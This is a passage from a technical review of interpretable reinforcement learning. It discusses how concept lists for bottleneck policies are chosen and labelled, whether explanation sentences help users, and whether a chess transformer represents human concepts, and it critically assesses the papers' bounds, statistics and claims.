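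With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the shift is at most 1, the loss from one decision at most 2, and the total loss at most 20. But no policy can be worth more than 10 in such a task, so the bound rules nothing out. Abel and colleagues note that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the maximum possible value, which happens here at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, values can be as high as 100, but the bound reaches that maximum at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. For "divisible by three", the bound is 380, while the largest actual loss from any starting state is 0.9.

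The bound is therefore mainly a reason to prefer lists with a small $\varepsilon$. Even that preference can be wrong, since $\varepsilon$ depends on the pair of merged states whose values differ most, and the agent may hardly ever encounter them. $\varepsilon$ also includes differences that don't affect the choice of action. Suppose Joe is on a clear platform and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the key. Walking toward it is worth 0.9 from two steps away and 0.39 from ten steps away. He should walk toward the key in both states, but a list that merges them has an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.51.

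### Searching for a good list

The algorithm, decision-relevant selection (DRS), starts with a trained agent that doesn't use concepts. It samples states from the agent's play, estimates their action values and looks for at most $k$ concepts that minimise

$$\sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\left(1 - Y_{s,s'}\right)$$

where $Y_{s,s'}$ can be 1 only if at least one chosen concept differs between the two states. Merging a pair of states thus costs as much as their difference in value. The list must also separate at least a given share, $\rho$, of the pairs in which the trained agent takes different actions.

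Raman and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But the search took less than ten minutes in every task, because the agent encountered few distinct combinations of concepts. In Pong, 228 yes-or-no concepts could form $2^{228}$ combinations, but 200,000 steps of play contained only 1,951.

They also prove that DRS finds the list with the smallest possible $\varepsilon$, but the proof covers a different version from the one they tested. It requires $\rho = 0$ and a rule that a pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger difference is separated too. Suppose one concept would leave a single pair merged, with a difference of 5, and another would leave ten pairs merged, each with a difference of 1. Without the rule, the sums are 5 and 10, so DRS picks the first concept, although its $\varepsilon$ is five times as large.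 With the rule, the ten small pairs no longer count as separated under the first concept, so its sum rises to 15 and DRS picks the second. The researchers dropped the rule and set $\rho = 0.75$ because this gave better results, which suggests that the worst pair is a poor guide to performance.

The quality of the original agent seems to matter less. In MiniGrid, DRS did equally well when the agent had trained for only 100,000 steps. If the agent's estimated action values are wrong by at most $\delta$, the chosen list's $\varepsilon$ is at most $4\delta$ above the minimum, though the proof of this bound also needs the extra rule.

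### Results with a quarter of the concepts

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in five tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), MiniGrid, Pong, Boxing and a simulator in which the agent chooses insulin doses to control a patient's blood glucose. Most of the concepts were thresholds on numbers, such as "ball velocity below −1". They compared DRS with three other ways of choosing concepts: at random, by how evenly a concept splits the states ("variance"), and by how much it reduces the spread of action values ("greedy").

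With perfect predictors and a quarter of the candidates, DRS beat the best of these by 159% in CartPole, 28% in MiniGrid, 5% in Boxing and 44% in the glucose task. It did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid, DRS usually picked three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which the variance and greedy methods left out. This choice makes sense because whether an agent in a given square needs to turn or walk depends on the direction it is facing.

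The percentages need some care because they depend on how rewards were scaled. The researchers rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 100, and for the glucose task they chose the rewards that would count as 0 and 100 (−20 and 40) after seeing how their policies performed. A policy that earned 22 would be 40% better than one that earned 10 on this scale, but 120% better in the original units. The appendix also reports a 131% lead for ten concepts in the glucose task, apparently in the same setting as the 44% lead.

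DRS also reproduced a list of attributes picked by people, but only in image classification. The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used come with 312 attributes, and most researchers use a hand-picked 112. DRS selected the same 112, and when it selected only 80, performance was within 0.6% of that with all 112. The simple variance method selected the same 112, so this test doesn't show an advantage for DRS.

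### Imperfect predictors

A policy usually has to estimate its concepts, and the more concepts it uses, the more likely it is to get at least one wrong. If 11 concepts are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all 11 are right in 57% of states. With 57 concepts, a quarter of the candidates for Pong, all are right in about 5% of states. Some errors are harmless, but Raman and colleagues found that 95% accurate predictors were not enough for near-optimal performance in Pong or the glucose task. In MiniGrid, they were enough for a score of 93 out of 100.

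A good list of concepts can't make up for inaccurate predictors. In CartPole, the best score with three concepts was 77 when the predictors were 95% accurate and 43 when they were 85% accurate. With only two concepts, the best score was 38. In MiniGrid, more accurate predictors made training faster, and more concepts raised the policy's final score.

A second version of the algorithm, DRS-log, takes errors into account. Suppose a concept differs between two states and the predictor is right with probability $\delta$ in each. The predictions still differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

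$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$$

If one concept separates two states, the chance that its predictions for them differ is 0.905 at 95% accuracy and 0.745 at 85%. If two concepts separate the states, each with 85% accuracy, the chance that at least one prediction differs rises to 0.935. This is a reason for DRS-log to separate important pairs with several concepts. Neither version gives a worst-case guarantee, because a mistake about one state can merge it with the state it most needs to be distinguished from.

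With imperfect predictors, both versions matched or beat the simpler methods in all four tasks, including Pong. Oddly, DRS compared better in Pong when the predictors made mistakes. The researchers think its concepts made better use of the uncertainty. But leakage may explain the result, because they passed the predictors' raw scores to the policy instead of rounding them to yes or no.

### Choosing concepts worth correcting

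The choice of concepts also affects what a user can achieve by correcting the concept estimates. To test this, Raman and colleagues shortened the training of the predictors and policies in every task except CartPole, then replaced a random half of the estimates with the true values. After these corrections, the DRS policies outperformed all the others, by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

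But the DRS policies were already ahead before anyone corrected their concepts. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS policy's own reward by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. Most of the 40% lead therefore came from starting with a better policy. DRS-log sometimes did worse after corrections because it had chosen its concepts based on the original error rates.

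The paper proves that lists with a smaller $\varepsilon$ do at least as well at any level of correction, but the proof assumes most of this conclusion. It assumes that a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a better policy when the predictors are perfect, and that if one list is better than another at some level of accuracy, it remains better at lower levels. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the results in Pong, where DRS trailed with perfect predictors but not with imperfect ones.

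### Labelling a few hundred states instead of millions

DRS can only choose from the candidate concepts it is given, so people still have to supply them, for instance by asking players, as Sreedharan and colleagues did. It also requires the value of every candidate in the sampled states, including the ones it will reject. In these experiments, those values came from the simulator.

Most of the labelling work usually comes during training. If the concept predictor trains alongside the policy, every state the agent meets needs labels. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) compared its method with a policy trained this way, which used 1 million to 15 million labels depending on the task. At five seconds per label, a person working eight hours a day would need 174 days for the first million.

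LICORICE reduces this number in three ways. First, it alternates between training the concept predictor and training the policy. The agent acts under its current policy, an annotator labels some of the states it visits, the predictor learns from those labels, and the policy then improves using the predictor. Labelling everything at the start would waste effort, because an untrained agent visits different states from a trained one.

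A second way to need fewer labels is to skip states that are nearly identical to ones already labelled. Two consecutive frames of a game differ by a few pixels and usually have the same concepts, so labelling the second adds almost no information. LICORICE therefore keeps only some of the states the agent passes through. If it kept each state with a probability of one in ten, the kept states would be ten steps apart on average.

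The third is to request labels for the states where they would help most. LICORICE trains several concept models on the labels collected so far and compares their predictions on the unlabelled states. If all of them predict a skull, a label would probably confirm the prediction. If three predict a skull and two don't, at least two are wrong, and a label will correct them. This technique can miss errors that all the models share, such as misclassifying the same white object as a skull.

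Ye and colleagues report no loss in performance with 500 or fewer labels in three simpler tasks (a version of CartPole played from images and two MiniGrid puzzles) and with 5,000 or fewer in Boxing and Pong. At five seconds per label, one person could produce 500 labels in about 42 minutes and 5,000 in about seven hours.

In the main experiments, though, the labels came from the simulators rather than people, and were always correct. Human annotators make mistakes, and they would be labelling the states where the models' predictions are uncertain, some of which may confuse people too. The number of labels also doesn't measure how long each one takes. An annotator can quickly see whether a door is open, but has to compare several frames to estimate a ball's speed.

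### Labels and definitions from language models

Ye and colleagues also replaced the simulator's labels with answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. This worked well in some tasks and less well in others. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

A machine annotator's mistakes can be worse than random errors if they are consistent. If GPT-4o occasionally mislabelled a ladder, the predictor could still learn the concept from the other examples. If GPT-4o called every rope a ladder, the predictor would learn to label ropes as ladders, and more labels from the same source wouldn't help. The predictor would also look accurate when tested against those labels, so someone would have to compare a sample of them with labels made by people to notice the problem.

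One response is to keep unreliable concepts out of the decision. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to mark the objects relevant to a robot's task, based on a written description of the task. The policy learns to reproduce these marks as a side task and earns a bonus for accuracy, which encourages it to explore around the marked objects. In five simulated tasks, the method tolerated both artificial errors and the vision-language model's own mistakes, and a real robot arm succeeded in 80% of its attempts at one task. But the method loses the main advantage of a bottleneck. The policy doesn't choose its actions from the concepts, so a correct mark on a cup doesn't show that the cup influenced the movement.

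Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, ask a language model for definitions instead of labels. Their agents combine a neural network with logical rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each concept in a rule, a small function takes the positions of two objects and returns a degree of confidence that the concept holds. In earlier systems of this kind, people wrote these functions separately for each game, because the same word needs different definitions in different games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, a diver can count as "to the right" at any height. In Skiing, the relevant position is the midpoint between two flags.

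A language model writes a general function for each concept, and the agent then adjusts it while learning to play. An extra term in the training objective penalises the function for moving away from the general version. If the penalty is too strong, the agent keeps a definition that doesn't suit the game. If it is too weak, "left of" can come to mean whatever earns reward, and rules that use it become misleading. Shindo and colleagues tune the strength of the penalty and vary it during training.

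In simplified versions of Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing, these agents matched or outperformed agents with hand-written concepts. The full games showed a trade-off between earning reward and completing the game's intended goal. The learned definitions differed between games in plausible ways. In Kangaroo, "left of" was active in horizontal bands along the platforms. In Skiing, it was active in a diagonal area above each flag, where a skier heading downhill would need to start turning. The Skiing concept therefore partly indicates when to steer, which suits the game but isn't what most people mean by "left of".

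## Explanations in sentences and their effect on users

A concept-bottleneck policy can show that "skull on left" has the value 0.97, but the user still has to work out why that made the agent jump. A sentence can explain the connection. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) trained a model that finds a suitable sentence for each move of an agent playing Connect 4 or the spacecraft game LunarLander. They also used the model to give the agent extra rewards during training, and then tested whether the sentences made people better at the games.

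### A stricter definition of a concept

In most of the work described so far, any property of a state that a person can name counts as a concept. Das and colleagues add three requirements. A concept must come from human knowledge of the task, so "capturing a queen" qualifies but "higher Q-value" doesn't. It must relate to the goal, so they accept "king safety" but reject "Knight in A4", which on its own doesn't relate to winning. It must also apply to many situations, which rules out a description of the whole board.

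By this standard, "avoids the skull" would qualify as a concept because it connects the jump to Joe's survival, while "skull on left" only describes the screen. A concept describes a state and an action, or several consecutive steps for a behavior such as a robot bending its arm. The definition leaves some moves without a concept, such as a pawn move that prepares the capture of a rook two moves later. AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1 might go unexplained for the same reason.

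### Matching sentences to moves

In Connect 4, players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four. Its concepts are winning, blocking the opponent's win, controlling the centre, making three in a row, and making three in a row that the opponent has already blocked. The LunarLander concepts include moving toward the centre, slowing down, reducing tilt and saving fuel. The researchers wrote one fixed explanation for each combination of concepts. They wrote nine for Connect 4, including one for neutral moves, and 13 for LunarLander. One example is "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance".

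The model consists of two networks. In Connect 4, one turns the boards before and after a move into a list of 16 numbers, $s$, and the other turns a sentence into a list of 16 numbers, $e$. Training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lVert s_i - e_i \rVert - y_i\right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. A fitting sentence at a distance of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum. A wrong sentence at the same distance adds 0.64, so training pushes it away. The result is a joint embedding, a shared space in which moves lie close to the sentences that fit them.

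To explain a new move, the program computes $s$ and picks the sentence with the nearest $e$. It never writes a new sentence, so in Connect 4 it effectively sorts moves into nine classes. It picked the right sentence almost every time in LunarLander and 88% of the time in Connect 4. Neutral moves made up 49% of the Connect 4 examples, so a program that always picked the neutral sentence would be right about half the time.

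A program used exact rules to label the examples, which were about 328,000 Connect 4 moves by a strong agent. In these games, the program could have used the same rules to choose the sentences without the model. The model would be more useful in a task without such rules, but people would then have to label the moves. At five seconds each, labelling 328,000 moves would take one person about 57 working days.

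### Rewarding moves that have an explanation

An agent rewarded only at the end of a game takes a long time to learn which early moves helped. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but someone normally has to decide which moves deserve one and how large it should be. State2Explanation automates the choice of moves by checking which concepts the retrieved sentence contains. The researchers still had to set the amounts. In Connect 4, they tried various values and settled on 1 point for controlling the centre or making three in a row, 5 for a block, 10 for a win, and nothing for a neutral move or a blocked three in a row.

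The agents used MuZero, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its moves and plans with those predictions. With shaping, the Connect 4 agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate. (A figure caption gives the saving as about 200 training steps, which seems implausible given that the agent trained for around 400,000.) The shaped agent learned about as fast as one that received its bonuses directly from the expert rules, even though the model had retrieved the wrong sentence for 13.9% of moves.

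There was no gain in speed in LunarLander. The comparison agent used the game's standard reward function. The researchers had taken both the concepts and the amounts from that function, so the two agents earned nearly the same rewards.

The Connect 4 result therefore shows that the bonuses help, but they could have been computed from the rules without any sentences. Das and colleagues were inspired by the protégé effect, the finding that people learn better when they explain what they are learning to others. But their agent doesn't write or read the explanations; it receives only a number. Bonuses can also distort what an agent learns. Two blocks earn as many bonus points as a win, so an agent might prefer long games with many threats to block. The reported win rates show no sign of this.

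### What players could do afterwards

Das and colleagues recruited novices online for the user studies and kept 75 for Connect 4 and 105 for LunarLander, 15 for each type of explanation. Participants played two practice games and three scored games. They then watched a trained agent play with explanations, without knowing it was an AI, and played three more scored games on their own.

Some groups saw no explanation, only the chosen action, or the action with its estimated value and the values of the alternatives. One Connect 4 group read the correct sentences from the rules instead of the retrieved ones. In LunarLander, full explanations are long and repetitive because "decreases speed" applies at almost every step, so the researchers also tried filtering out reasons that weren't urgent and grouping repeated steps into one instruction. The table shows how much the average score per move changed,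 with standard deviations in brackets.

| Explanation | Connect 4 | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.039 (0.222) | −0.051 (0.191) |
| Action only | −0.041 (0.114) | −0.049 (0.136) |
| Action and values | −0.104 (0.346) | −0.067 (0.211) |
| Correct concept sentences | 0.256 (0.318) | not tested |
| Retrieved concept sentences | 0.215 (0.194) | −0.043 (0.192) |
| Retrieved, filtered | not tested | 0.034 (0.190) |
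| Retrieved, grouped | not tested | 0.100 (0.154) |
| Retrieved, filtered and grouped | not tested | 0.156 (0.182) |

In Connect 4, the retrieved sentences raised scores significantly compared with showing users no explanation, only the action, or the values. The advantage over no explanation was 0.25 points per move, but with 15 people per group it could plausibly be as low as 0.10 or as high as 0.41. In LunarLander, the full sentences didn't help, and only the version with both filtering and grouping was significantly better than no explanation.

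The scoring in Connect 4 favours the concept sentences, because participants earned points for the same things that earned the agent its bonuses, and only the groups with concept sentences read explanations that named those things. A gain of 0.215 per move is about two points over ten moves, which a player could get from two extra moves in the centre. The study measured this score, not games won, so it shows that people learned to play the moves the sentences recommend, but not that they became harder to beat.

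### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Participants in every group tended to agree that their play had improved, even those who saw no explanation and whose scores fell slightly. People in all the explanation groups also tended to agree that the expert's reasoning had helped them understand the game, so their opinions could not have shown which explanations worked.

A larger study found a similar gap with summaries of an agent's whole strategy. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) turns what an agent sees and does into text, with familiar terms such as "key", "door" and "wall". A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then condenses many episodes into a short description of the agent's habits. It wrote, for example, that one agent turns toward the nearest key or door. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred these summaries to videos of selected highlights. Each participant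 then saw either a text or a video summary and had to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. For one of the three agents, people who read text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pacman agents, one each to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, and lose a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal using one of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

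| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but the sentence barely helped them identify the goal. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right 20.8% of the time. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation works. None of these explanations used a set of named concepts, so the results don't show how well concept sentences would do.

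### A sentence that fits the move may not be the reason

State2Explanation's model receives the states before and after a move, but not the agent's activations or its search. If an agent picked column 4 at random and happened to block a win, the user would still read that it played there to block a win, which was the move's effect but not the agent's reason.

Some LunarLander sentences give reasons that can't support the action. One type lists "conserves side fuel usage" as part of the reason for firing the main engine. But the reward function deducts 0.3 points for firing the main engine and only 0.03 for a side engine, so fuel is a reason against using the main engine.

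Das and colleagues tested how often the model retrieved the right sentence, how fast the agent learned and how well people played. None of these tests shows that the agent's choice depended on the concept in the sentence. Training with bonuses makes blocking more likely to influence the agent's choices, but doesn't establish why it made a particular move. One could check this by removing the opponent's threat from the board and seeing whether the agent still plays in column 4.

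In an example from *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an engineer robot in a simulated rescue mission heads east, which could mean that it is going to clear rubble or explore a new room. The researchers train a decision tree to imitate the agent and give a language model the tree's questions and answers for the current state. If those questions are only about unexplored rooms, the robot is probably exploring.

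They tested this on 20 ambiguous states in which the robot was exploring. The explanations gave the right strategy in 18 of them, but the exact goal in only seven. Given samples of the agent's behaviour instead of the tree's path, the language model never identified the strategy. Like other distilled copies, the tree may not use the same concepts as the original agent.

In their user study, the explanations helped people predict the agent's next actions, but people struggled to notice invented facts in them. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), which also gave a language model decision-tree paths, found no significant correlation between how often explanations contained invented facts and how well the language model predicted actions. A correct prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is true.

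Summaries of an agent's strategy have the same problem. Admoni and colleagues had graduate students compare the summaries with their own observations. Based on the students' judgements, the summaries had an average precision of 0.84, with partial matches counting half. All of the students who judged one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls". But the students had also seen only the agent's behaviour, so their agreement can't confirm why it behaved that way. The researchers also cite an agent's 93% success rate as evidence that it turns toward the nearest key or door, although an agent that chose a more distant key could succeed as often.

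### Concepts as decision support

People may also use a model's concepts while they make a decision. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied this with 705 participants. The study tested classifiers of emails and pictures, not agents, so no decision affected the next case.

In one study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow. Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants worked alone, saw the model's answer, saw the answer with six concepts such as "striped chest", or saw both and could change the concepts to update the answer. The table shows how often participants were right.

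| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts people could change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with either type of concept support than when working alone, but not significantly better overall than with only the model's answer. The exception was emails the model misclassified, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

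Bogani and colleagues also report that people who changed the sparrow model's concepts did better than those who saw only its answer (86% versus 79%, p = 0.049). This comparison leaves out 30 of the 86 people who could change the concepts, because they never did so. Those who remained may have been more motivated. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

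People used the controls to change wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%, and changing concepts did not improve accuracy. People who used the controls were also less likely than those who saw only the answer to agree that the model could outperform a novice, which may be a reasonable response to seeing its mistakes.

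Unlike these studies, the State2Explanation experiment tested explanations as training and not as support during a decision. Bogani and colleagues point out that its participants played alone before and after seeing the explanations. They also describe an earlier study in which people played Blackjack with a concept-bottleneck model. It gave some evidence that changing concepts helps when the model is often wrong, but it had only 13 people per condition and no group that played without AI.

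### What a user test should measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. A common test is to ask what the agent will do next, since the correct answer is easy to obtain. But State2Explanation's sentences begin with the action, so they would give the answer away. *RACCER* (2023) used a better design, in which people studied an agent in ten states and then predicted its actions in ten others without explanations. Still, predicting single moves reveals little about whether people understand a plan that takes hundreds of steps. Asking people to identify the agent's goal tests this more directly.

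To test whether people can spot an agent's errors, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) asked them to predict whether the agent would succeed from a new starting point. People who had seen counterfactual examples of its behaviour were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% in the "random" condition. With about 20 people per group, this is weak evidence of a benefit.

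The third option is to measure how well people perform the task, as in the Sokoban study and the lessons for grandmasters. This is the most practical test if the aim is to teach or assist people. It needs a control group, which the grandmaster study lacked. Better performance also doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, because people can learn a good move from an invented reason. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgements can reward persuasive explanations, and its benchmark measures fidelity separately.

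A test could combine prediction and error-spotting with two agents that usually make the same moves for different reasons, such as a Pong agent that follows the ball and one that follows the enemy's paddle. After seeing explanations from ordinary games, participants would predict what each agent does when the enemy's paddle stops moving. Faithful explanations should let them predict which agent will miss the ball. Sentences chosen only from the state and the move would not, because they would be the same for both agents whenever the agents moved alike.

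## When the user's concept and the agent's concept differ

An explanation can accurately describe how the agent decided and still mislead a user who understands its words differently. The agent's network may compute something slightly different from what the user means by "skull on the left", or it may compute nothing like it.

Sometimes the user names a concept the agent doesn't represent. The agent that learned nearly perfect chess on a 4-by-5 board had only a weak trace of "in check" in its network. Someone who asks whether it moved its king because of a check may get an answer that makes sense for the position but has little to do with how the agent chose the move.

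In other cases, the agent relies on something the user has no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They suspect that AlphaGo recognised a general pattern that nobody has yet described. An explanation limited to familiar terms would leave the pattern out or replace it with the nearest familiar idea.

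The user and the agent can also apply the same word to different states. AlphaZero and the old Stockfish both estimate how good a position is for White, but apparently only AlphaZero's network takes into account that a queen is about to be captured. This mismatch is the hardest to notice because the word usually seems to fit. Suppose a user and an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge agree about "skull on the left" in 99% of frames and disagree only when the skull is one platform below. A test on random frames would show 99% agreement, but the explanation would be wrong every time Joe walked above a skull.

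Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share will turn out to differ when examined closely. This is a premise of their work, so it still has to be tested for each concept.

### Familiar concepts in shuffled chess

One way to test whether a network's concept matches a person's is to look at unfamiliar states. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* does this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting positions to stop players from relying on memorised openings. A knight outpost, a safe advanced square for a knight, means the same in all of them.

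The study examines a network that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained to play chess without search (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has 270 million parameters. To make the training data, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion examples. The network receives a position and a move, and predicts which of 128 ranges the winning chance falls into. It then plays the legal move it rates highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Because it learned from stored examples instead of reward, it isn't a reinforcement learning agent.

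The probes tested for six concepts, including control of the centre, knight outposts and open files. For standard chess, the labelled positions came from the 1,500-position Strategic Test Suite. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept.

The researchers used three kinds of probe. The first is a concept vector $v$, found by minimising

$$\lambda \lVert v \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \max\left(0,\; v^\top r_i^- - v^\top r_i^+\right)$$

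Here $r_i^+$ is the list of activations for a position with the concept, $r_i^-$ is the list for a position without it, and $B$ is the number of pairs. The second term penalises the vector whenever it gives the position without the concept the higher score. Like the formula for AlphaZero's plans, this one is smallest when every weight is zero. The researchers must have avoided that solution, but they don't say how. The second probe is a sparse linear classifier like those used on AlphaZero for yes-or-no concepts. The third is a small neural network that uses the activations for all 79 items in the transformer's input, while the other two use only the last item.

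The table shows the accuracy of the concept vectors, in percent.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 68.7 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
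| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 82.2 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

The linear classifier usually scored several points lower than the vector, and the small neural network scored between 52% and 70%. Part of the gap between the vector and the linear classifier may come from the scoring. A vector without a threshold can only rank positions, so its accuracy is presumably the share of pairs it puts in the right order, which is easier than classifying each position. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that classifies 77% of positions correctly corresponds to about 85% of pairs in the right order.

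When the researchers trained probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three methods. The drop averaged 7.6 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 11.7. The study's summary gives a drop of 10–20%, but its table shows relative drops of 2% to 15%. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts.

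The network can't simply be recalling whole positions. It solved 95.4% of the 10,000 chess puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues tested it on, and only 1.33% of those puzzles started from a position in the training data. The patterns the study refers to must therefore be ones that recur across many positions. But the probes, rather than the network, could depend on such patterns. If knight outposts in standard chess usually come with a castled king, a probe may partly detect the castled king. It would then do worse in Chess960, even if the network represented outposts perfectly in both games.

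Probes trained only on Chess960 positions should show whether the concepts are present, but they often did even worse. The researchers suggest that such positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that the probes had too little data. With a fifth of the positions held out for testing, each probe had to fit 1,024 weights using at most 192 positions, only 32 of which had the concept.

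The researchers also say that the network's play collapses in Chess960, but they report no Chess960 games. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) studied another transformer, trained to copy moves. It played Chess960 nearly as well as standard chess against people on Lichess, although it adapted its strategy only partly in harder tests. So a lower probe score in Chess960 doesn't necessarily mean poor play.

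### When concepts fade in the deeper layers

The study's other main result is that concept vectors became less accurate with depth across the four layers probed (2, 5, 10 and 15). They were about 80–85% accurate in the early layers for well-defined concepts, but by layer 15 accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers describe the early layers as representing chess much as people do, and the later ones as "alien".

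The falling scores show that the concepts are harder for these probes to detect in deep layers, which doesn't mean the network doesn't use them. It may use a knight outpost in its early layers to estimate the chance of winning, and later layers may then need only the estimate. The same uncertainty arose when AlphaZero's scores for threats fell after an early peak.

The early success is also hard to interpret, because the study has no control that probes the raw input or an untrained network. Layer 2 is close to the input, so a probe there may rely heavily on the position of the pawns. The input even includes the network's chosen move, so a probe for "advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn" might succeed by detecting that the move pushes one of those pawns.

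The researchers infer a conflict between playing well and thinking like a person. But they examined only one network, and its deep layers don't form a stronger player than its early ones, since the network needs all of them to choose a move. A better test would compare networks of different strength. Ruoss and colleagues also trained versions with 9 million and 136 million parameters, which scored 2025 and 2259 in the tournament where the large one scored 2299. If human concepts were harder to find in the stronger networks, that would support the claim.

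### "Left of" in different games

Even people change what they mean by a word when the situation changes. Shindo and colleagues trained agents that follow logical rules, and in those rules "left of" has to depend on height in the game Kangaroo but not in the game Seaquest.

For Kangaroo, a language model wrote a function that is true if the player is to the left of the ladder and within 8 units of its height. In Seaquest, the same function would return false for a diver 30 units to the right of the submarine and 40 units deeper, so the submarine would not set off toward the diver. A definition that ignores height would fail in Kangaroo, where it would send the player toward a ladder two floors up.

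GRAIL replaces the fixed function for each concept, such as "left of", with a small neural network that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number from 0 to 1. The networks learn from reward, but the one for "left of" gets feedback only through rules that send the player right, so training pushes its meaning toward "going right leads to reward here".

To limit this drift, the system compares the learned function with the language model's version at each update, on a grid of 49 by 49 distances. It adds the disagreement, $L_{\text{align}}$, to the training objective with the weight

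$$c\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the current training step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $c$ sets the initial strength. Halfway through, the weight is half its initial value, and at the end it is zero. (The researchers also tried a constant weight.)

They train the concepts in a simplified game without enemies, where the agent earns rewards only for major achievements. In this game, the agent acts only by its rules. They then freeze the concepts and train a second, pixel-based policy in the full game. The table shows the average scores in the simplified games.

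| Source of the spatial concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 | not reported |
| Written by GPT-4o, fixed | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| Written by Claude, fixed | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |

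GRAIL nearly matched the expert definitions, and the fixed definitions from language models did much worse in Kangaroo. But in Seaquest and Skiing, learning from reward alone worked about as well as the better GRAIL version and beat the other. The evidence that the language model's guidance improves play therefore comes mainly from Kangaroo. The results may also slightly overstate GRAIL's performance, because they use the best of four values of $c$ for each game and only three runs of each agent.

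In both full games, the agents with higher scores achieved the game's goal less often. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's definitions scored 8,155, against 5,925 for the agent with expert concepts, but it reached the baby kangaroo only 0.79 times per game, against 3.48 for the expert-concept agent. In Seaquest, the agent with expert concepts scored 4,706 without ever rescuing all the divers. The two GRAIL versions rescued them all about once per game but scored only 334 and 868.

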